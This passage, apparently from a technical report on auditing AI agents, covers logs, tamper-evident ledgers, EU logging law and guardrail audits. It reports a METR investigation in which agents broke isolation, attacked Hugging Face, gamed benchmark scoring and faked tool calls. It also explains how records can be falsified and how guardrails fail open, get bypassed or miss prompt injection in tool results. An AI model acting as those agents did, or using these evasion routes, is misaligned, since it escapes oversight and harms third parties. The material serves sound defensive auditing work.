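Another log may hold a field that the trace lacks. The gateway's log shows where each message was delivered, so adding it to the record would restore the recipients, provided the auditor can match its entries to the trace. Matching them is much harder without correlation IDs. In Zhao's example, the email from the hour when the grant log was lost also lacks a correlation ID.

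The policy version is another field that is easy to forget. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a trace can record a tool call without the version of the policy that allowed it. If the firm changed P-7 in mid-March, an auditor with such a trace would need another record of which version applied to each email.

### Retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs

An action can look innocent when the trace leaves out what came before it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a trace shows an agent querying customer records and sending an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt to send an email, and that the agent then changed the content and got a person's approval on the second attempt. The auditor needs those steps to decide whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

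Nian and colleagues call this kind of context "lifecycle coverage". They divide a run into phases, such as an attempt, a refusal or an approval, and measure the share of phases that the record includes. If the run above had five phases (the query, the blocked attempt, the rewriting, the approval and the sending) and the trace included only the first and last, the share would be 40%. A second measure, the gap burden, adds up the length of the missing phases, because a record that includes 90% of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

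Nian and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these measures. A trace with no refusals might come from a run in which nothing was refused, or from a harness that doesn't log refusals. They suggest that the software could mark the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open. In the meantime, an auditor could ask the firm to try to send an email that its policy check must block, then check whether the trace records the refusal.

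Handoffs between agents cause a similar problem, because a trace that names only the agent that sent an email doesn't show where the instruction came from.

Public documentation suggests that developers pay more attention to logging an agent's actions than to the controls on those actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources on agents. Of these 63 sources, 37 clearly described traces, but only six made clear at what point a person or a policy could stop the agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed sources, so a typical product may document even less. Some firms may also have controls that they don't describe publicly, which these counts would miss.

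### What happened and why

In the trace of March 4, the agent read a file and then sent an email. The order of the spans doesn't show that the file led to the email. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reader has to infer the connections.

Some traces also include the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. This text may not explain why the model acted. Suppose the reasoning before the press email said that the user had asked for the document to go to a journalist. The auditor would know that the model wrote this sentence and then sent the email, but not whether the user had asked or whether the model would have sent the email without writing the sentence. Reasoning can also leave things out. According to OpenAI's card for Astra, the model reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor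 did.

To test whether a factor caused an action, a researcher would have to run the agent many times with and without that factor and see whether the behavior changed. A trace records only one run, but many claims don't depend on the cause. For example, P-7 requires a grant for each email, and the press email had none, so it violated P-7 whatever caused the model to send it.

After a serious incident, people want to know why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn from the records. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization,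 spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

The investigators' main records were about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of a single agent, and a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. From these, METR established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

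METR also estimated how much it was missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, since most transcripts had small gaps. This is the same kind of check as comparing the mail gateway's deliveries with the email agent's log. The board was a weaker second record than a gateway because the agents wrote it themselves. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered it in any important way, but can't rule it out.

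The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate these to reconstruct the timeline of the incident, and it checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

METR was much less certain about motives. It had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. An agent could give several reasons.

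| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to, or information about, the benchmark's scoring program | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the scoring program, and about 30% as motivated mainly by solutions or records of other attempts. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and it didn't have time to check the labels in detail. It therefore concludes only that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding the scoring.

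Reasoning text is still worth keeping. Early in the incident, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. They could have submitted these for a perfect score, but spent days on other schemes. This would have been very hard to understand from a log of their actions alone. In their reasoning and in messages to each other, the agents wrote that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, though OpenAI ran no such check. This explanation is convincing because the reasoning, the messages and several days of behavior all fit it, which is better evidence than one agent's account of itself.

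METR couldn't test the explanation experimentally on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The volume of text also forced METR to rely on AI to read most of it. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the remaining 5% or so of the agents. Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it was deceptive. These problems especially affect findings that something was rare, because Sol could have missed other cases through error or bias. For example, a search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which did so.

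Some events had no recorded explanation. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an unidentified outside process ended their runs, because so many stopped together and it saw no agents discussing a shared deadline.

People who read only the published report see less evidence than METR did. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR for that claim and for the transcripts, about 7% of which contained tool calls that agents had faked, in what appear to have been small tests.

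### What European law requires

METR had detailed transcripts because OpenAI happened to keep them. In the European Union, the AI Act will oblige some firms to keep logs. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let both the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) monitor the system.

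Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. If a firm deletes its logs after exactly six months, an auditor who arrives in October may find none from March. The duty covers only logs under a firm's control, so a customer of a hosted platform may not hold the most detailed ones.

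Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which are already subject to EU safety rules. Zhao gives both dates. An agent that only summarizes documents and emails them probably falls outside both groups. The agent would probably fall under Annex III if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

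Article 12 lists log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces in a crowd. These systems' logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify fields such as the recipient of an email. As Zhao observes, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

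Technical standards could add some of this detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao wrote in September 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging, and found nothing in the available documents about which records would settle a particular claim. A firm that follows a European standard can benefit from a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, but only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a draft has no such effect. For now, a buyer who wants the log to include recipients and grants should ask for those fields by name in the contract, along with a storage period long enough to complete an audit.

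## Testing whether a trace is complete and true

An auditor could check the March 4 trace because the mail gateway and the authorization server had logged the same email. Many agent actions, such as editing a file or running a program, leave no entry in any other log. For those, the auditor has only the harness's trace, and the operator may offer a hash chain or a signature as proof that it is reliable.

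### What a seal protects

A harness can seal its own record with a hash chain or a signature. This seal protects a false entry as well as a true one, because the hash function accepts any text and the harness holds the signing key.

Within that limit, seals work well. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder that chains an agent's events, groups them into batches with a hash for each batch, and publishes those hashes on a blockchain. They tested each of four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 synthetic events:

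| Tampering | Detected by the chain | By chain and batches | By chain, batches and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different readers different versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event. There were no false alarms. In all these tests, though, the tampering came after the recorder had written down the original event. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, so the log can omit an action that bypasses the recorder. If an intruder takes over the machine, any entries the recorder writes from then on may be false.

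*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that older logging standards leave the same gap. Signed syslog, for example, lets a receiver detect that a message went missing on the way. But the standard doesn't specify which events must produce a message, so someone has to draw up that list for each application.

### What agent frameworks keep

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software packages that supply a harness, to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen of the frameworks came from a survey of coding agents, and the sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps such a record. Three keep an append-only log of their own, one of them with a checksum that the harness computes itself. The rest keep no append-only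 log.

An AI model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated the exercise, also found no such record, and gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen. No person checked these verdicts, but two people re-judged a sample of the model's verdicts on other properties. They agreed with 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80% minimum, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The audit covers only what the frameworks themselves provide, and a firm could put its own independent log around any of them.

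### Valid seals on false records

Dai and colleagues then tested a hash chain on a harness that falsified its records. They added the chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and modified the harness in two ways. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

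The researchers forced those errors, but records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model returns several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs of the released version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked at least one tool call the model had made. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing.

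Almost all the missing calls were ones that SWE-agent had refused to carry out. An auditor could therefore still count the agent's actions with little error, but would be misled about what the agent had tried to do. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those were SWE-agent's. The affected records looked complete and orderly, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had kept their own log.

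### What a careful reader can tell

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong with a record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks. Eight recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for up to seven minutes per attempt, which gave 140 primary runs. The researchers later ran all five harnesses again with DeepSeek V4 (140 runs) and three of them with GPT-5.5 (84 runs).

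Three AI models read the records of the primary runs and had to name the fault the agent had been working on. With each record they received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which came from the harness. In a separate test, they had to judge whether someone had altered a record. For this the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, by removing an item, rewriting one, or adding one for an event that never happened. Volunteers read one record per task for the first test and all the altered and clean records for the second. The table gives their majority verdicts.

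| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped the models find faults. Given only the final code, no model identified the fault in more than 17% of runs. Sonnet may have had an advantage in the primary runs because it also drove the agents, but it still identified the fault in 83% of the DeepSeek runs and 88% of the GPT-5.5 runs.

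The readers were much worse at detecting alterations. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records and someone has altered 100 of them. At these rates, Sonnet would flag 49 of the altered records and miss the other 51, and it would also flag about 45 clean ones. Gemini would flag 85 altered records but also about 380 clean ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers kept improving the script that made them until a model shown both copies side by side could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. A model from another company still picked correctly 61% of the time, so some signs of tampering remained. Cruder changes would probably be easier to spot.

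The readers also overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark which ones were independently supported, meaning that they rested on something other than the agent's own words. A fixed rule then determined who had written each passage. Sonnet marked 87% of its quotations as independently supported, but only 69% were under the rule. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the lower figures are generous, because the rule accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

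Omissions were the hardest to notice. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether records from the falsified aider runs, and honest ones from the same harness and tasks, were faithful accounts:

| Record | Sonnet: called unfaithful | DeepSeek: called unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False sentence added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

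Neither model could reliably tell a record with a missing reply from a complete one. Sonnet caught the false sentence every time, probably because it described a test run and the record contained no test output. But when the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor who reads a trace to find out what the agent did may therefore accept a false entry that they would have caught by asking directly whether the trace was accurate.

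### Why better reading can't settle completeness

Zhao gives a mathematical argument that no method of reading the audited party's records could solve this problem. It relies on a simplified model with three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
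- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

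Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. Of three possible emails, a and b have grants and c doesn't. In World 1, the agent sends only a and b. In World 2, it also sends c but leaves it out of its log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Did every email have a grant? | Yes | No |

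A rule that uses only the agent's log has the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, which leaves "undecidable". This is Lemma 1: if a sound rule receives the same records in two worlds and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

Corollary 1 extends this to whole classes of evidence. If, in every possible world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records that the rule uses, then a sound rule can never return "supported". Returning "supported" is wrong when the claim is false. When the claim is true, there is another world where the agent commits one extra violation and omits it from its log, and Lemma 1 applies to these two worlds.

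Corollary 3 covers sealed traces. Omitting an email changes neither the sealed entries nor an outside party's checkpoint of them, so an auditor still cannot tell whether the email was sent. Signing, chaining or checkpointing the agent's own entries therefore cannot justify a finding of "supported".

The gateway's log does distinguish World 1 from World 2, because email c appears in it. If the authorization server's log is complete and contains no grant for c, the two logs together contradict the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that would have exposed any violation, including ones nobody suspects.

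The argument's first assumption is unrealistic, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness record something that hadn't happened. Dropping it wouldn't let the audited party's log rule out a violation, because the agent could still omit one. But it would weaken any contradiction that relied on the agent's own entry to show that the agent acted. The assumption that the independent writer is accurate matters more, because an auditor who finds the gateway unreliable can no longer tell the worlds apart.

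The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A gateway's log provides no evidence about emails that can leave by another route. The same problem affects designs that claim completeness from the start. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes its record as "complete by construction" because the system produces an evidence record for every decision. That may be true of the decisions that pass through the system, but an auditor would still need evidence that the agent had no other way to act, and the system's own records can't provide it.

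A second log may also leave open whether the first is complete. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and contains three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The authorization server has no grant matching the fourth. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The email's status remains undecidable until another record shows who sent it, so Zhao recommends that the gateway also log which client program sent each message.

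### Keeping a second account of the run

Dai and colleagues built a second writer for coding agents. It relies on two things that no harness can avoid, which are calling the model and acting on its environment. The method works as follows:

1. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the harness and the model, logs every request and every reply.
2. Other software logs each process that starts and each file that changes during the run. Later versions also log exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, which show whether they failed.
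3. Both sets of entries go into a ledger outside the harness's control. The writers can add rows but can't change or delete them. A hash links each row to the one before, and a public service timestamps the latest row.
4. Another program copies the harness's record as it grows, which exposes later edits to the file.
5. After the run, a script splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
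6. A query lists units that are in the ledger but missing from the record. These are omissions.
7. A reverse check lists units that are in the record but missing from the ledger. These are fabrications or rewritten entries.

The last two steps correspond to the accountant's tests of completeness and occurrence. They compare text mechanically, so they don't rely on a reader's judgment. This seems to matter, because giving the AI readers the ledger changed how often they named the fault by only two points or less on the primary runs. The researchers didn't test whether the ledger helped readers find alterations.

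The script for each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the record. Most formats also need exemptions for text that never passes between harness and model in that form, such as an output that the harness shortened. The exemptions depend only on the record's structure, never on its wording.

### How well the comparison worked

The two checks found the falsehood in all 28 of the aider runs where the hash chain had found none. The harder tests gave the checks one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would receive it:

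| Runs | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model. That output is therefore missing from the ledger's log of model traffic, and the reverse check treated it as fabricated. The researchers had planned an exemption for this in one record format and extended it to two more after reading the results. An exemption written to remove known false alarms will perform well on them, so the figure of 1 in 115 is weak evidence.

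The GPT-5.5 runs are a better test because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. They found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions, with no false alarms in 84 clean runs. If those 84 runs were independent, this would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 3.5% with 95% confidence, but they repeat the same 14 tasks, so the true bound is looser. The query reported missing units in 15 of the clean records, but these were real omissions because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

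The researchers tested whether the check produced no false alarms only because it never flags anything. They compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a run of a different task, and the check flagged all 199.

The third row includes a correction the researchers made after running their preregistered scoring script. The script couldn't properly read one harness's database and found only three of its eight omissions. After the researchers corrected the reading, they found all eight. Without the correction, the total would be 47 of 56.

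The researchers also asked an AI model that knew the rules to try to add false entries. Its attempts exposed one gap, which the researchers closed with a small repair.

### What the ledger misses

The checks can miss changes to entries that are exempt from them. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, they missed one rewritten entry. It changed a failed test to a passed one in the run's last tool output, which was exempt. The exit code can show that the test failed, but the ledger holds no other copy of that output. The reverse check also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because no second party witnesses them.

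Logging only the model's traffic would leave a larger gap. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it changed failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the record, so comparing the two did not reveal the change. The change took effect in 11 of 14 runs. Checking exit codes detected it in all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 unmodified runs.

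These tests covered only short coding tasks, five harnesses and one operator. In coding, most actions are processes and file changes that the operator's machine can log. An email agent acts through a mail service, so the firm would also need the mail gateway's log. The proxy could show that the model asked to email a certain recipient, but only the gateway could show a message the harness sent that the model hadn't requested.

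### Storage, privacy and trust

The ledger needs a modest amount of storage. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, its essential contents took 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The researchers' actual ledger took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept every version. The proxy added a median delay of about one millisecond per call. Sealing also adds little overhead. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, though publishing hashes may add fees.

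These measurements come from small tests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether a ledger stays complete and fast under real load, which work on tamper-proof logs has tended to neglect. If a second writer dropped entries under heavy traffic, a harness that had recorded them correctly would look as if it had fabricated them.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log of model traffic contains every document the agent reads. Zhao advises that the second record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, and that the firm limit who can access the record and how long it is kept. For policy P-7, the gateway could log the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash without storing the attachment. But this minimal log couldn't support the reverse check, which needs the text of the model's replies. So a firm must decide in advance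 whether it wants to prove where its emails went or to verify the whole trace.

Encryption can let an operator show an auditor the full content of some events without revealing the rest. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the log contains hashes and basic details, while the full content of each event is stored separately, encrypted under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and confirm that the content matches the log. The operator controls the keys, so this works only if the operator cooperates. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

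The ledger also depends on an honest operator. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. They also gave the ledger's two writers separate database accounts. These measures restrain the harness, but the operator owns the database and so could remove its protections and rewrite the ledger.

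An auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs a copy of the records that the operator can't change, and the model's provider may have one. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Both checks gave the same results on the provider's copies as on the ledger.

Other auditors may not have such good evidence. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives months later depends on how long the provider keeps them. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The copies also cover only what passed between the harness and the model, so an auditor can't use them to detect a failed test that the harness reported as passed to both the model and the record. If a firm runs a model on its own servers, no outside provider has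 copies. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger is then only a consistency check under the operator's control.

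## Checking what a guardrail did

Suppose the email firm also runs its agent behind a guardrail, and the guardrail's log for March shows no blocked emails. Perhaps no email broke the firm's rules, but the log would look the same if no rule covered email, if the check had crashed, or if the agent had sent its mail by a route that bypassed the check. To tell these cases apart, the auditor first needs to know what kind of check the firm used.

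### Rules, validators and classifiers

The simplest guardrail is a rule on tool calls, which can list the tools an agent may use and set conditions on their arguments. The conditions matter because a permitted tool can do harm with the wrong argument. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. An agent may need it every day, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down. Other rules cover several calls at once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VIGIL, a system that checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. Such a rule could stop an agent from emailing a file it had read from a confidential folder.

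A validator checks that data has the required form, for example that a field contains a date. Some validators check the model's answers, while those in Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* check a tool's inputs and outputs. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes Guardrails AI as one of the frameworks that center on validators and on repairing data that fails them. Software can reject an output that fails validation, correct it, ask the model to try again, or log the failure and pass the output on. An auditor who finds "validation failed" in a log therefore has to look up which of these the firm chose.

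A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. Some firms use a general language model for this and ask it whether to block a message. Classifiers can catch harmful text that matches no fixed pattern, but they are slower than pattern filters. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the classifier takes 358 milliseconds per call, while all the other layers together take about 11 microseconds. The pattern filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts.

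Many products combine the types. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system with 170 rules that passes ambiguous calls to a language model. Its rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that its developers wrote, and 97.0% with four optional rules that they added for compatibility with the benchmark. An auditor who sees either figure should ask which rules the firm has loaded.

### One request through NeMo Guardrails

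NeMo Guardrails is an open-source framework from NVIDIA, which calls its checks rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five. Suppose alvarez, the user in Zhao's example, asks the agent to summarize a folder and email the summary to the outside lawyer. If the firm had set up all five, the request would pass through them as follows:

1. Input rails check the request before the model receives it. They can reject it, which ends the processing, or alter it, for instance by masking personal data.
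2. Dialog rails decide whether to run an action, call the model or give a fixed reply.
3. Retrieval rails filter the passages that the software has found in the firm's documents.
4. Execution rails check an action's arguments before it runs and its result afterward.
5. Output rails check the model's reply and can edit or block it before alvarez reads it.

NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, but they mainly check the conversation, and the email is sent through a tool call. Execution rails apply to actions that run inside NeMo's own pipeline. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, the application runs the tool itself, between two calls to the library. If the email firm's harness does the same, an execution rail probably won't check the email.

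For such harnesses, NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two further rails. They run only on IORails, an experimental engine that a firm has to switch on. When the model asks to send an email, one rail checks that the application declared a mail tool and that the arguments fit the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. If the schema requires only that the recipient be text, the rail accepts the press address as well as the lawyer's. The application can also supply the tools and schemas with each request, in which case the harness itself determines what the rail allows.

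Two other gaps matter for an email agent. First, IORails skips the output rails when a reply contains a tool call and no text, so a rail that removes personal data from the agent's replies would miss personal data in the body of an email. Second, input rails on the default engine don't check tool results, and NVIDIA warns that unsafe content can reach the model this way. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a tool returned a threatening phrase in place of a customer's ID. The assistant repeated the phrase to the user when it had only input rails, but refused to answer when it also had an output rail. IORails checks the form of a tool result but not its content. So if the agent reads files through a tool, instructions hidden in a file could reach the model despite the firm's input rails.

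### Four reasons for a missing block

When an email went out and the log shows no block, the auditor has four possibilities to consider:

| What happened | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The check ran and allowed the email | The mail tool was on the list and the arguments fitted the schema | An entry for this call with the rule and its decision |
| No rule covered the email | The firm had rails for the conversation but none for tool calls | The configuration in force that day |
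| The check failed open | The classifier's server timed out and the software let the email through | An error entry, and the setting for errors |
| The email bypassed the check | The agent ran a script that sent the mail directly | A delivery in the mail gateway's log with no matching guardrail entry |

A check fails open if an error lets the action go ahead, and fails closed if an error stops it. NeMo's tool-calling rails fail closed. So does its connection to Cisco's checking service, unless the firm changes a setting that NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* calls `fail_open`. Mend's guardrails fail open by default, according to its *Error handling*. When one crashes, the request can continue, and the result contains `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. An auditor who searched only for triggered enforcement would mistake that crash for a pass.

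According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, IORails now reports an error when it can't interpret a content-safety model's answer. Older versions treated the check as successful, so an "allowed" result from one of them is weaker evidence that the model judged the content safe.

A rule can also appear in the configuration without running. If the firm misspells the name of a tool-calling rail, NeMo falls back to the default engine and runs neither of the tool-calling rails. The only sign is a warning in the log, unless the firm has set the software to stop in such cases. According to another page, NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, an unsupported configuration instead causes an error at startup. The two pages seem to describe different versions, so the same mistake might stop one firm's agent and disable another's checks with only a log warning.

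A check can be bypassed without an attack. NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* explains how the calling program can switch off whole categories of rails for a single request. An agent that can run code may also reach the network without making a tool call that the framework checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that limits on processes and network requests cover some of these routes.

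Even a recorded block needs checking, because the software may not have enforced it. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes guards that add their verdicts to the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. The system needs a separate layer to reject the tool call. An auditor who found only a block from the guards would still have to confirm that the tool call did not run.

### Auditing a guardrail

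The auditor first obtains the configuration and software version in force when the email went out. For NeMo, the auditor needs the configuration file but also needs to know which engine ran, which tools the application declared, and whether the request switched any rails off. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* says firms don't have to list dialog and execution rails in the file. In the IORails settings, `tool_output` covers the calls that come out of the model and `tool_input` covers the results that go back in, the reverse of what someone thinking about the tool would expect.

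Next, the auditor matches the mail gateway's deliveries to the guardrail's log entries to confirm that the email passed through the check. Where the check attaches also matters. Wang rates interception as strong when the governing code runs inside the harness or in a hook just before each tool call, and as weak when the code only receives a report after the call. A cryptographic attestation can sometimes prove that a particular guardrail ran.

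The third task is to read the verdict and find the rule behind it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, NeMo can return a log of each rail that ran, with its name, its decisions, whether it stopped the request, and its start and end times. When a language model made the decision, NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* shows how to retrieve the exact prompt sent to that model and its answer. But the calling program has to request these details each time, so a firm that didn't request them at the time may not have them. The agent's trace may still help distinguish a policy block from an internal error, because IORails returns a different fixed message for each when the request is non-streaming.

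Finally, the auditor tests the check on cases with known answers. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a NeMo interface that applies the rails to a message without generating a reply and also accepts tool data. The firm may not need its production system for these tests, since Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) explains how to test a configuration on an ordinary computer. For policy P-7, the auditor could submit an email with a valid grant, one without a grant, and one whose grant names a different file. A fourth test could disconnect the classifier to see whether the check fails open.

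These tests should use the March configuration, because the firm may have fixed a fault since then. They show only that the check works when something calls it. To test whether the agent's emails reach the check, the firm has to let the agent try to send a forbidden email in a setting where a failure would do no harm.

### The Aegis test

Firms may also offer published test results as evidence that a guardrail works. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a tool-call guardrail that members of their group developed. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as pending until a person decides.

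Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, including prompt injection, unauthorized tool use and data theft. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 benign calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, which is negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide on a pending call.

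A guardrail with a perfect score on 48 attacks could still miss up to about 6% of attacks (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), by the same calculation as for zero failures in a system card. This upper bound assumes that the attacks were a random sample of those the guardrail will face, but the researchers selected them. Real attackers can also study a guardrail and look for something it misses, so the true miss rate may be higher.

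At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, 10,000 benign calls would produce about 120 false alarms. That rate comes from only six flagged calls among the 500 benign ones tested. If the 500 were a random sample, the 95% range would be roughly 40 to 260 false alarms per 10,000 calls. The test calls were database queries, file reads, requests to other software and text processing, so the rate for emails with attachments could be quite different.

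Because one task can involve many calls, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) counts flagged tasks as well as flagged calls. If each call has an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, a task with 20 calls has about a 21% chance of at least one. If ten attacks were hidden among the 10,000 benign calls and Aegis caught them all, about 120 of its 130 alarms would still be false, so an auditor can't treat a block as proof that someone attempted something improper.

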